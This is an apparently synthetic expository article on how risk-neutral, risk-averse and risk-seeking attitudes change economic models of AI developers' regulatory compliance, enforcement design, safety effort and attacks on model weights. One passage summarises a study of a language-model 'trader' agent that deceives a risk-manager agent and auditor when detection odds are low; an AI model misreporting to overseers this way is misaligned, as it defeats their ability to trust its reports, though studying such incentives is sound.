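# Risk-neutral, risk-averse and risk-seeking agents in models of AI developer compliance and attack

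## Attitudes to risk and the basic model of compliance and attack

In economics, an agent's attitude to risk is the way it compares a gamble with a sure payoff. A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its average payoff. A risk-averse agent would rather have that average for certain, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble. The idea comes from the study of insurance and investment, but it also matters for AI governance, the rules and institutions that control how companies build and release artificial intelligence. An AI developer that skips a required safety test is gambling that the regulator won't find out, and a hacker who tries to steal the developer's AI model is gambling too. Models of these two choices usually assume that both agents are risk-neutral, and some of their conclusions depend on that assumption.

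### The two decisions

Suppose that breaking a rule brings a developer a gain G, which might be the cost of compliance it saves or the revenue from an earlier launch. With probability p the regulator detects the violation and imposes a fine F. The product pF is the expected penalty, and a risk-neutral developer violates the rule if

G > pF

*Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) illustrates this with a parking meter. A space costs €3, the fine for not paying is €20, and wardens catch one unpaid stay in ten. The expected fine is €2, less than the €3 charge, so a risk-neutral driver doesn't pay.

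*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same comparison to a company that handles personal data in India. Compliance costs 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million). A company that doesn't comply risks the statutory maximum fine of 250 crore plus a reputational loss of 100 crore. The paper sets the probability of these losses at 0.15, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by the probability that the regulator then detects and sanctions it. The expected loss is 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying, and compliance is cheaper at any probability above about 2.9%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine. With a tenth of that fine and the same reputational loss, the break-even probability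 rises to 8%.

A similar calculation applies to the European Union's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that bringing a system into compliance can cost as much as €400,000, against fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. For a €35 million fine, the break-even probability is about 1.1%, but it is higher for ordinary duties because the Act reserves its top tier of fines for prohibited practices. The paper also notes that high compliance costs push a firm to get around the rules, while heavy fines push it to keep to their letter. A firm under both pressures may look for an arrangement that is technically legal but defeats the rules' purpose, an option the basic model leaves out.

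An attacker's sum looks a little different. Let V be the prize from a successful attack, q the probability that the attack fails, L the loss on failure (lost access, say, or a prison sentence) and c the cost of trying. A risk-neutral attacker strikes if

(1 − q)V − qL > c

or, rearranged, if q is below (V − c)/(V + L). Failure costs the attacker the prize as well as the loss L, whereas the developer in the first inequality pays the fine but keeps what it gained by the violation.

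*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives nearly this condition for a software agent built on a language model. Its "trader" agent gains V if a "risk manager" agent accepts a non-compliant proposal and loses L if an audit exposes it. Misreporting brings no expected gain once the probability of detection times (V + L) is at least V minus any extra cost of producing the false report. The paper's printed inequality adds that cost, but it should be subtracted, because a higher cost makes lying less attractive. The payoffs have the same structure as those for breaking into a data centre, although deceiving an auditor is a different act.

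Neither inequality applies to everyone. Entorf points out that some people obey the law whatever the odds and others never do, so a threatened penalty only affects the people in between.

### What the agents may not know

So far the agents know every quantity in the inequality. A real developer often does not, and this is what governance uncertainty means. It can concern four things:

- **Which rules will apply.** A developer that starts work on a model under one law may release it under another, and insurers do not generally sell cover against a change in the law.
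- **What the rules require.** A rule that demands an outcome looks absolute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how such a rule softens in practice once the regulator issues guidance. A firm's main task becomes running a suitable governance system, no governance system prevents every failure, and regulators then find it hard to justify stringent penalties for an isolated one. The duty ends up near "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care and short of an absolute obligation. Where exactly the line falls, the developer has to guess.
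- **How likely enforcement is.** A regulator without access to a model's inner workings has to judge it from a sample of evidence. As *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) observes, a model that fails on one sample may well pass on another. If errors run in both directions, a developer that did comply also faces some chance of punishment.
- **How large the sanction will be.** Statutes tend to set ceilings, and a fine of "up to" €35 million could be a small fraction of that. The economist Gary Becker noticed the general problem early. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, remarks in a note that both the probability and the size of punishment might be treated as distributions, because they depend on which judge, jury and prosecutor the offender happens to get.

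A risk-neutral developer can summarize the possible penalties by their average. Risk-averse and risk-seeking developers also care how far the possible outcomes lie from that average. A developer that cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes faces what economists call ambiguity, which needs further theory.

### Utility and the price of risk

Economists model attitudes to risk by replacing money with utility, a number u(w) that measures how much the agent values having wealth w. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. He counts psychic as well as monetary income in the gain and converts the punishment into its monetary equivalent, so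 the model is not limited to financial gains and losses.

For a developer with wealth W, the condition for violating becomes

p·u(W + G − F) + (1 − p)·u(W + G) > u(W)

and for an attacker the condition for striking becomes

(1 − q)·u(W + V − c) + q·u(W − L − c) > u(W)

If u is a straight line, both collapse into the earlier inequalities. Everything that risk attitude adds comes from the curve of u.

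A concave utility function gets flatter as wealth rises, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An agent with this function is risk-averse, because losing a given amount lowers utility more than gaining the same amount raises it. A convex utility function gets steeper, which makes the agent risk-seeking. *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology* (Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett, 2017) gives the example of a coin flip that pays $10,000 on heads and nothing on tails. For someone whose utility is the square root of the money, heads is worth 100 units and tails 0, so the flip is worth 50. The average payoff of $5,000, paid for sure, is worth 70.7, so this person prefers it to the flip.

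They would accept as little as $2,500 for sure instead of the flip, because the square root of 2,500 is 50, the same as the flip's expected utility. This amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the average payoff of $5,000 minus the certainty equivalent, which is also $2,500. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most an agent would give up to be free of the risk. It is positive for a risk-averse agent, zero for a risk-neutral one and negative for a risk-seeking one.

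The premium is as large as half the average payoff because the person in the example starts with nothing. If the same person started with $1,000,000, the premium on the same flip would be about $6.

There is a formula for this. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, discussed a measure of risk aversion for small gambles, −u″/u′ (how fast the slope of utility falls, relative to the slope itself), and related it to the risk premium. Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same measure independently, so the formula carries both names. Let final wealth have mean m and variance σ², and call the premium π. By definition, u(m − π) equals the expected utility of the gamble. For a small gamble the first of these is roughly u(m) − π·u′(m), and the second is roughly u(m) + ½σ²·u″(m). Setting them equal gives the Arrow-Pratt approximation:

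π ≈ ½ · R · σ²/m, where R = −m·u″(m)/u′(m)

The premium is half the agent's relative risk aversion, R, multiplied by the variance and divided by wealth. The variance grows with the square of the stake, so a gamble one tenth the size has one hundredth of the premium.

For a fine F that arrives with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)F². Dividing the premium by the expected penalty pF then leaves something quite handy:

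π/(pF) ≈ ½ · R · (1 − p) · F/m

So the extra deterrence a risk-averse agent feels, as a share of the expected penalty, depends mostly on the size of the fine relative to the agent's wealth.

### A running example

Suppose three developers each have wealth 100 and can gain 10 by violating a rule. A violator faces a fine F with probability p. The developers differ only in their utility functions, which are ln w (risk-averse, R = 1), w (risk-neutral, R = 0) and w² (risk-seeking, R = −1).

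If p = 0.5 and F = 20, a developer that complies stays at 100. A developer that violates ends with 110 if it is not caught and 90 if it is. The average is 100, so the risk-neutral developer is indifferent between complying and violating.

| Utility | Certainty equivalent of violating | Risk premium | Choice | Fine at which it is indifferent (p = 0.5) | Probability at which it is indifferent (F = 20) |
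|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln w | 99.5 | 0.5 | complies | 19.1 | 0.475 |
| w | 100 | 0 | indifferent | 20 | 0.5 |
| w² | 100.5 | −0.5 | violates | 21.1 | 0.525 |

The approximation gives the same premiums, since the variance is 100 and half of 100/100 is 0.5. The same table applies to an attacker that has wealth 100, no cost of trying, and an even chance of winning a prize of 10 or failing and losing 10. It too ends with 110 or 90.

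The three developers make different choices, but only just. If the fine is below 19 they all violate, and if it is above 21.2 they all comply. Risk attitude decides the matter only in the narrow band between. The band widens as the stakes grow. With a gain of 50 and a fine of 100, the average is still 100, but the certainty equivalents become 86.6 for the risk-averse developer and 111.8 for the risk-seeking one. (The approximation, which gives premiums of 12.5 and −12.5 here, is starting to drift.)

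### Why modellers assume risk neutrality

Models assume risk neutrality partly because it is convenient. With linear utility, the developer's wealth drops out of the inequality, so the modeller does not need to know how rich the firm is or what other gambles it is taking. Expected penalties for separate violations also add up. In the Indian example, a single probability threshold determines the decision, whereas with logarithmic utility the threshold would differ from firm to firm.

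Diversified ownership also supports treating a large listed company as nearly risk-neutral. If a shareholder has 1% of their wealth in a developer and a fine destroys a fifth of the company's value, they lose only 0.2% of their wealth, so they should care little about the spread of possible outcomes. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) used published estimates of individual risk tolerance to bound what a company's risk tolerance should be if it reflects its shareholders' preferences. (Risk tolerance is the inverse of risk aversion, so a higher value means the firm is closer to neutral.) For large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders, the bounds were much higher than the values decision analysts typically suggest. However, this result concerns how a company should act on its owners' behalf. Its managers make the decisions, and they may be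 more risk-averse because their job and often much of their savings depend on the firm. The argument is weaker still for a young developer whose founders hold most of the shares.

The remaining reason is that the stakes are often small relative to wealth. Arrow showed that an agent who maximises expected utility will always take a sufficiently small share of any favourable bet. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, showed that such agents are nearly risk-neutral over much larger stakes than most economists had appreciated. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If the curvature of their utility function explains the refusal, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

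Suppose the bet is scaled down to losing $10 or gaining $11. An agent who refuses it values the dollars just above their current wealth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the dollars just below. If they would also refuse it when $21 richer, they value the next dollars at most 10/11 as much again. With further refusals at higher levels of wealth, these fractions compound, until a dollar $880 above the starting point is worth at most 1/2,000 of a dollar at the starting point. No one's valuation of money falls that fast, so an agent with a sensible attitude to large gambles must be almost risk-neutral about modest ones.

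In the parking example, risk aversion would make paying the meter the better choice for a driver with logarithmic utility only if the driver had less than about €32. Similarly, if a developer worth one year's revenue faces a fine of 7% of revenue, risk aversion with R = 1 adds at most 3.5% to the weight of the expected penalty. In the Indian example, near the break-even probability, it adds about 17% for a company worth 1,000 crore rupees and less than 0.2% for one worth 100,000 crore.

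Rabin, however, observed that real people do turn down such bets, and concluded that expected utility must be the wrong explanation of why they do. He favours loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss from the status quo more strongly than an equal gain. A modeller who uses expected utility may therefore treat agents as risk-neutral when stakes are modest, but this does not justify assuming that the people who run a company, or attack one, will behave that way. Some penalties are also too large to treat as modest stakes. An order to withdraw a developer's only product threatens the whole firm, and a prison sentence is not small relative to anything an attacker owns.

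### Tastes and effective attitudes

A risk-neutral agent may also act as if it liked or disliked risk, because of the way money turns into final payoffs. Suppose that, in the example, any developer whose funds fall below 95 has to raise emergency finance at a cost of 5. The fine then leaves the middle developer, whose utility is w, with 85. Its average outcome from violating is 97.5, so it complies. Suppose instead that there is no such cost, but an investor pays a bonus of 5 to any developer that reaches 110. The average is then 102.5, so the middle developer violates.

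A developer's effective risk attitude is the one an observer would infer from its choices alone. Costly outside finance is a common source of effective risk aversion in firms, while limited liability, which caps a firm's losses at what it owns, pushes firms towards effective risk-seeking.

A company may have only an effective attitude to risk. Smith does not assume that a company has a utility function of its own, and its behaviour towards risk comes from the positions of its shareholders, managers and lenders. The distinction matters to a regulator because an effective attitude can change with the payoffs, even though tastes are mostly fixed. If the developer complies only because emergency finance is expensive, a cheap line of credit will end its compliance even if the rule, the fine and the odds of detection stay the same.

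## How likely and how large penalties should be

A regulator can raise the expected penalty by catching more violators or by fining each of them more. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled that he began thinking about this choice when he was late for a student's oral examination. He weighed the price of a car park against the likelihood and size of a parking ticket, and left his car on the street. As he walked away, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when deciding how often to inspect parked cars and how much to fine their owners. The city chooses the probability p and the fine F, which the driver takes as given, and its best choice depends on how drivers feel about risk.

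### Certainty against severity

A developer's expected utility from violating is, as before,

EU = p·u(W + G − F) + (1 − p)·u(W + G)

If the regulator raises the probability p by 1%, EU falls by 1% of p·[u(W + G) − u(W + G − F)]. If it raises the fine F by 1% instead, EU falls by about 1% of p·F·u′(W + G − F). Both changes add the same amount to the expected penalty. To see which one hurts more, divide both expressions by pF and compare what is left:

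[u(W + G) − u(W + G − F)]/F against u′(W + G − F)

The left side is the average slope of the utility function over the range of wealth that the fine takes away. The right side is the slope at the bottom of that range, which is the developer's wealth after the fine. If utility is linear, the two are equal. A concave function is steepest at the bottom of the range, so the right side is larger and severity deters more than certainty. A convex function is flattest there, so certainty deters more. Becker proved this in a footnote in 1968.

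If the expected penalty stays at 10, a fine of F gives the violator's outcome a variance of 10(F − 10), which is 100 for a fine of 20 and 700 for a fine of 80. A rarer, larger fine therefore leaves the average outcome unchanged but increases its variance, which makes violation less attractive to a risk-averse agent and more attractive to a risk-seeking one.

The lowest probability that deters each of the three developers with wealth 100 and a possible gain of 10 is given below, assuming that an indifferent developer complies.

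| Fine | ln w (risk-averse) | w (risk-neutral) | w² (risk-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.841 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| 40 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
| 80 | 0.073 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 110 (everything) | any above 0 | 0.091 | 0.174 |

A modeller can safely assume that developers are risk-neutral when fines are small and frequent, as in the top rows, but not when they are large and rare. A regulator that makes this assumption and sets a fine of 20 will misjudge the p that risk-averse and risk-seeking developers require by about 5%. With a fine of 80, it would set p at 0.125, which is 70% more enforcement than the risk-averse developer needs and a third less than the risk-seeking one needs.

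The risk-seeking column also shows that an agent can keep breaking a rule at an expected loss. With a fine of 80 and p = 0.15, the expected penalty is 12 and the gain is only 10, but the developer with utility w² still violates. Becker concludes more generally that whether crime earns more than legal work depends on offenders' attitudes to risk, and only indirectly on how good the police are.

The theorem holds for an attacker if the penalty includes the prize V, which the attacker forfeits by failing, as well as L. A 1% rise in the probability of failure q lowers a risk-neutral attacker's average payoff by 1% of q(V + L), while a 1% rise in L alone lowers it by only 1% of qL. When V and L are equal, raising q is therefore twice as effective as raising L by the same percentage, even though the attacker does not seek risk. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) include the lost gain in the penalty in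 *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, where a thief forfeits the stolen goods and pays a fine, and a polluting firm pays the clean-up cost it had avoided plus a fine.

For the same reason, inferring people's risk preferences from how they respond to penalties can mislead. Judges and lawyers have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and from this Becker concluded that offenders must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. *Certainty, severity, and their relative deterrent effects* disputes this and argues that the greater effect found for certainty could be an artefact of how researchers specify their statistical models.

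### The case for large fines and few audits

Becker judges an enforcement policy by the total loss to society, which is the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Fines have a low social cost because they only move money from one party to another, whereas prison requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's time.

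Suppose a regulator supervises 100 of the risk-neutral developers, and an audit always exposes a violation. With a fine of 20, it has to audit 50 developers to keep them all compliant. With a fine of 80, it has to audit 13, and if it fines violators everything they have, it only has to audit 10. Compliance is the same in each case, so the regulator saves money by fining as heavily as it can and auditing rarely.

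Polinsky and Shavell (2005) give the general proof in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the field. If a fine is below the offender's wealth, the state can raise it and cut enforcement spending so that the expected fine, pF, stays constant. This saves money without changing behaviour, so the original fine was not optimal. Becker did not put a ceiling on fines, and later writers pointed out that his argument implies setting the fine at whatever the maximum is. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summarised this conclusion in 1973 as "hang offenders with probability zero".

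The same model implies that the regulator should tolerate some harmful violations. If the expected fine equals the harm, the violators who are only just deterred would have gained almost as much as the harm they would have caused. Deterring them brings almost no net benefit, but the audits still cost money. The optimal expected fine is therefore somewhat below the harm.

Becker thought that risk aversion strengthened the case for rare, heavy punishment, because lowering the probability of punishment, p, and raising its size, F, to match would then reduce both offences and enforcement costs. The case fails for risk-seeking offenders, because the same change leads to more offences, and the best policy generally combines a moderate probability with a moderate punishment. He also suggested that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century governments in English-speaking countries punished severely and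 caught few offenders because spending on police and courts was visible, and cutting it while toughening sentences appeared to cost nothing.

The argument holds under expected utility, and Dhami and al-Nowaihi show that it also holds under rank-dependent utility, in which people distort probabilities, and under cumulative prospect theory, which adds loss aversion and a reference point. Whether people actually respond to rare, extreme penalties in this way has to be tested in experiments.

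### When bearing risk is a cost

Becker's view of risk aversion leaves out the people who will always violate because their gain is large. Rare, heavy fines expose these people to a lot of risk. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, first proved that this can make a smaller, more likely fine the better policy.

Suppose all developers have utility ln w. Most can gain 10 from a violation, but some can gain 30. The regulator can deter the first group with a fine of 20 at p = 0.475 or with a fine of 80 at p = 0.073. Neither policy deters the second group.

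| Policy | Average fine paid by an undeterred developer | Its certainty equivalent | Its risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 20, p = 0.475 | 9.5 | 120.1 | 0.4 |
| F = 80, p = 0.073 | 5.9 | 121.2 | 2.9 |

Moving from the first policy to the second reduces revenue from fines by 3.6 per undeterred developer, because p must fall by a larger factor than F rises to keep deterrence constant. The developer gains only 1.1 of this. The remaining 2.5 is a net loss, equal to the increase in the risk premium. But the regulator carries out 0.4 fewer audits per developer. If a tenth of developers are undeterred, the rare, heavy fine is better than the smaller, likelier one only if an audit costs more than about 0.6.

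The heavy fine is not worthwhile here even if the regulator gives no weight to rule-breakers' welfare, including how they feel about risk. The state still loses 3.6 in revenue for each rule-breaker, which other taxpayers have to make up, and nothing offsets that loss once the rule-breakers' welfare is left out. The audit would have to cost 0.9 before the heavy fine was worthwhile.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument concerned rules that some people should break, such as a contract that costs more to perform than the performance is worth. Kaplow's 1989 working paper *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, published in 1992, extended the argument to acts that nobody should commit. The only assumption he added was a limit on the size of the fine, which makes deterring everyone too expensive.

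In his main example, everyone is moderately risk-averse, has wealth of 12 and can commit an act that does harm of 1. Nine in ten would gain 0.1 from it and the rest would gain 1. Deterring the high-gain group would take a detection probability of nearly 4%, and enforcement costs rise so steeply that this would use up almost all of the benefit. The best policy deters only the low-gain group, with a probability of 0.6% and a fine of 9.84, although the state could collect about 11.9. Compared with a fine of 11.9, enforcement costs roughly 0.0004 more per person, but the cost of bearing risk falls by 0.0007.

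However, risk aversion can also favor the maximum fine. When Kaplow's model assumes much cheaper enforcement, the best policy is to deter everyone with the maximum fine, including people whose gain equals the harm they do. Deterring them brings no direct benefit, but people who comply bear no risk. A regulator therefore cannot decide whether to lower the fine just from knowing that developers are risk-averse. It also needs to know how many would violate anyway and what it would cost to stop them.

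Even where Kaplow's argument supports a lower fine, the reduction is modest. The best fine in his example is still 82% of the person's initial wealth. Real fines are usually a tiny part of what violators own, and Kaplow thinks the burden of bearing risk is unlikely to explain why they are so low, since a slightly higher fine would add almost no risk. If a fine is 2% of a firm's wealth and the firm has logarithmic utility, doubling the fine and halving the audits changes deterrence by about 1%. Polinsky and Shavell conclude in their survey that in many areas, including parking, income tax and corporate safety violations, the state could double fines and save a good deal on enforcement without losing any deterrence.

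The optimal penalty also depends on the type of liability rule. Under strict liability, a party pays whenever it causes harm, while under a fault-based rule it pays only if it fell short of a standard. If the regulator can afford to enforce the standard and never makes a mistake, everyone complies and nobody bears any risk, so Polinsky and Shavell find that the maximum fine is optimal again, even with risk-averse agents. Most duties on AI developers are closer to fault-based rules, since a developer that runs the required tests is supposed to be safe from punishment, but the weak point in applying this result is the assumption that the regulator never makes a mistake.

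Prison reverses the result. Some people find each additional year in prison worse than the last, which makes them risk-averse about sentences. The state can then lengthen the sentence and cut the probability more than proportionally, so the average time served falls. This saves the cost of keeping prisoners, whereas a lower average fine loses revenue, so the longest possible sentence is optimal. Other people suffer most from the first months, because of the stigma or because later years seem remote. This makes them risk-seeking about sentences, and a shorter, more likely sentence may be better. An attacker could easily be risk-averse about money and risk-seeking about prison, so a modeller describing its attitude to risk has to say which penalty it faces.

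### Partial compliance

The models so far assume that each developer either complies or violates, but in practice a developer can run most of the required tests and skip a few. In the standard model of this choice, from *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972), a taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that the authorities may investigate.

To apply it to a developer, let W be its wealth if it complies fully and x the amount it saves by skipping tests. If the regulator doesn't notice, the developer ends with W + x. If it does, the developer has to pay for the tests after all, plus a penalty of δ for each unit it tried to save, and ends with W − δx. Each unit skipped brings an average gain of

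1 − p(1 + δ)

A risk-neutral developer looks only at the sign of this number. If it is positive the developer skips everything it can, and if it is negative it skips nothing. A risk-seeking developer also goes to one extreme or the other. A risk-averse one may stop in between, because each further unit adds more risk than the one before. With utility ln w, the best amount to skip is

x = W·[1 − p(1 + δ)]/δ

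as long as this lies between zero and the full cost of the tests.

The running example fits this model if the tests cost 10 and δ is 1, because a developer that skips all of them then ends with 110 or 90. The risk-averse developer skips all the tests if p is 0.45 or less, half of them if p is 0.475, and none once p reaches 0.5. A probability of 0.48 was enough to make it comply when its only options were to comply fully or violate fully, but when it can also skip only some tests, it skips tests that cost 4 at that probability.

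In this model, therefore, risk aversion limits how much a developer violates but does not affect whether it violates. A risk-averse developer starts skipping tests at the same p as a risk-neutral one because, as Arrow pointed out, a risk-averse agent will take a small enough share of any favourable bet. A regulator that wants complete compliance has to make the average gain from the first skipped test zero or less.

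The formula also shows how the violation responds to other changes:

- **Probability and penalty.** A rise in either reduces the violation. In the example, each extra percentage point of p removes 2 units of skipped tests.
- **Wealth.** A richer developer skips more in absolute terms, as does any agent whose aversion to a given gamble declines with wealth. Whether it skips a larger share depends on its relative risk aversion. With ln w, the best x is a constant share of wealth.
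- **The cost of the rule.** This result is the strange one. If the tests become more expensive, full compliance leaves the developer poorer, W falls, and the formula implies that it skips less.

The tax version of that last result, known as the Yitzhaki puzzle, is that a higher tax rate should lead people to evade less, and a rate of 100% should make them declare everything. Dhami and al-Nowaihi report that most of the evidence contradicts it. The result depends on a penalty proportional to the tax evaded. Allingham and Sandmo had based the penalty on undeclared income, so a higher tax rate also made each hidden dollar more profitable and could either increase or reduce evasion. Fines under AI law generally don't scale with the cost a developer avoided, so a more expensive test raises the gain from skipping it without raising the fine, and violations are more likely to increase.

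The model also predicts quantities poorly. According to Polinsky and Shavell, American authorities audited 1.7% of individual tax returns in 1995 and ordinarily charged a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. A taxpayer with logarithmic utility who faced that audit rate and penalty on all their income would hide all of it. Real taxpayers hide less partly because employers withhold tax on wages, which makes much income hard to hide. Still, Dhami and al-Nowaihi estimate that expected utility predictions about tax evasion are wrong by a factor of up to 100.

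### What limits the size of a fine

The offender's wealth limits how large a fine can be. A violator in the running example has at most 110, so no fine will deter the risk-neutral developer if p is below 0.091, or the risk-seeking one if p is below 0.174. The risk-averse developer looks easy to deter at any probability, but only because ruin is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility, and founders who can close one company and open another do not view ruin that way.

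A regulator can partly avoid this problem by punishing the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A fine for the rupture would have to be $10 million, but a fine for using the tank would only have to be $1 million, which the firm is more likely to be able to pay and which exposes it to less risk. However, someone has to estimate the expected harm in advance, which is feasible for storage tanks but much harder for a new AI model.

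Mistaken penalties are a further reason for restraint. If the regulator wrongly punishes compliant developers with probability r, a risk-neutral developer violates when G > (p − r)F, so errors weaken the incentive to comply. They also impose risk on compliant developers. Suppose 2% of audits of compliant developers end in a false finding. With a fine of 20 and p = 0.475, the risk premium of a compliant developer with utility ln w is about 0.02. With a fine of 80 and p = 0.073, it is about 0.12, even though false findings are much rarer. If the regime works, nearly all developers comply and therefore bear this risk.

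Kaplow makes a similar point about people who break a rule without realising it. Someone who misunderstood the tax code won't respond much to a higher fine, but still bears the risk of paying it. He suggests it may be better to spend more on detection and set lower fines, even if some deliberate violators then keep breaking the rule.

The argument for maximum fines also assumes that the regulator can change F without affecting p. Becker himself doubted this, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. Polinsky and Shavell note that a heavier fine also gives offenders more reason to hide what they did. Either response lowers p as F rises. Concealment is probably the greater worry with AI developers, because the regulator depends on them for much of its information.

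Finally, if the law imposes the maximum penalty for small offences, it cannot punish large ones more. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. Their usual example is a kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence and so has no legal reason to spare the victim. Likewise, if skipping a single test costs a developer everything it owns, it loses nothing more by also concealing a dangerous result, unless the second offence makes detection more likely. Kaplow considers this a weak argument against large fines, because prison remains available for the worse offence and today's fines are far below offenders' total wealth. His reply works well for individuals, but a court cannot imprison a company, so it works for a developer only if the law can also punish the people who made the decision.

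## Safety effort, accidents and who bears the loss

A developer that complies fully with a rule is normally safe from the fine, but safety work seldom rules out an accident. It makes an accident less likely or less harmful, and the developer has spent the money whether or not one happens. A risk-averse developer therefore does not always spend more on safety than a risk-neutral one.

### Two kinds of safety effort

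*Prevention and Precaution* defines self-protection as investment that reduces the probability of a loss, and self-insurance as investment that reduces its size. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the distinction in 1972. For an AI developer, testing a model for dangerous behaviour before release is mostly self-protection, while keeping the ability to shut the model down quickly is mostly self-insurance.

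Suppose a developer has wealth of 100 and faces a 20% chance of an accident that would cost it 50. For 5, it can buy a shutdown system that would halve the loss. The system reduces the expected loss by 5, which equals its price, so a risk-neutral developer is indifferent. Every risk-averse developer prefers to buy it, because it raises wealth after an accident from 50 to 70 and lowers wealth otherwise from 100 to 95, leaving average wealth at 90. With utility ln w, where w is final wealth, the system raises the certainty equivalent from 87.1 to 89.4.

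Now suppose a developer can spend the 5 on tests that cut the probability of the accident by 0.1 but leave the loss at 50. The tests also save 5 on average, whatever the starting probability, so the risk-neutral developer is again indifferent. The other two developers' choices depend on the starting probability.

| Probability of accident | Average outcome | Variance, without and with tests | Certainty equivalent for ln w, without and with tests | Certainty equivalent for w², without and with tests |
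|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 90 | 400, 225 | 87.1, 88.2 | 92.2, 91.2 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | 72.5 | 619, 619 | 68.3, 67.9 | 76.6, 76.6 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 55 | 225, 400 | 53.6, 52.3 | 57.0, 58.5 |

In the first row, the risk-averse developer pays for the tests. In the last row, it refuses and the risk-seeking developer pays. A developer with a 90% chance of an accident is fairly sure of ending with 50, and the tests make its future less certain. They also lower its wealth after an accident from 50 to 45. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, explain the puzzle by this second effect, since self-protection takes money from the agent in the state where it is already poor.

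*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) was the first paper to show that greater risk aversion increases self-insurance but does not always increase self-protection. In its best-known example, with quadratic utility, greater risk aversion increases self-protection only if the probability of loss is below one half.

The tests in the middle row of the table change neither the average nor the variance, but the developer with utility ln w still refuses them because they make the bad outcome both rarer and worse. Economists call an agent that dislikes this kind of change prudent, or averse to downside risk. Under expected utility, this means that the third derivative of u is positive, which is true for ln w but not for w², where it is zero. Because of prudence, the ln w developer will pay for the tests only if the starting probability is below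 0.43, rather than 0.55. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives a larger example, in which an agent with wealth 200 can pay 30 to cut the chance of losing 100 from 65% to 35%. The average and variance stay the same, but every prudent agent declines.

Later work showed that an increase in risk aversion raises self-protection if and only if the less risk-averse agent's loss is unlikely enough. However, the threshold depends on both agents' utility functions, and Peter considers it far from obvious how to test the result empirically. He also reports a proof that, under expected utility, for any two agents there is one safety technology on which the first spends more and another on which the second does. Hofmann, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, finds that when agents can also save, those with more concave utility always choose more self-insurance, but choose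 more self-protection only if the loss is improbable enough.

Most of the accidents that worry AI regulators are improbable for any single release, so risk aversion should usually lead to more prevention. The exceptions are near-certain failures, such as some user finding a way around a model's safeguards. A risk-averse developer may sensibly spend little on lowering the probability of a bypass from 90% to 80%, and more on limiting what the user can do afterwards. In such cases, a modeller who represents caution by raising a risk-aversion parameter will get the wrong answer.

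### When the harm is larger than the firm

So far the developer has borne the whole loss, but an accident can also harm other people. Suppose a firm worth 100 can gain 10 by releasing an unsafe model that has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 of harm to others. The expected harm is 50, five times the gain. But the firm can pay at most 110, its original worth plus the gain, so its expected loss is at most 5.5. A risk-neutral firm would therefore release the model even if the courts would hold it liable for all the harm. It would release at any accident probability below 9.1%, although the release benefits society only if that probability is below 1%.

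Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell analysed its incentives in a 1986 article. If the firm had to pay in full, it would end with 110 or −890, but limited liability turns any negative result into zero. The owners' payoff is therefore flat as long as the firm owes more than it has, and rises with the firm's net assets once they are positive. This makes the payoff convex, like a risk-seeker's utility function, so the firm prefers rare disasters to frequent accidents with the same expected harm. It would turn down a release with a 50% chance of causing harm of 100, because it could pay for that harm and would lose 50 on average.

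The firm also spends too little on safety. If tests would cut the chance of the accident from 5% to 1%, they would lower the expected harm by 40, but the firm would pay at most 4.4 for them. It would pay nothing for a shutdown system that halved the harm from 1,000 to 500, because either loss would bankrupt it. A judgment-proof firm therefore has a weak motive for self-protection and, for the largest accidents, no motive for self-insurance.

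van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, apply the argument to AI companies. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms larger than its capitalisation. Two features of real lawsuits weaken the incentive further. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think it unfair, and many victims can't trace their loss to an AI system. Someone who loses their bank login to an AI-assisted thief may never learn that AI was involved.

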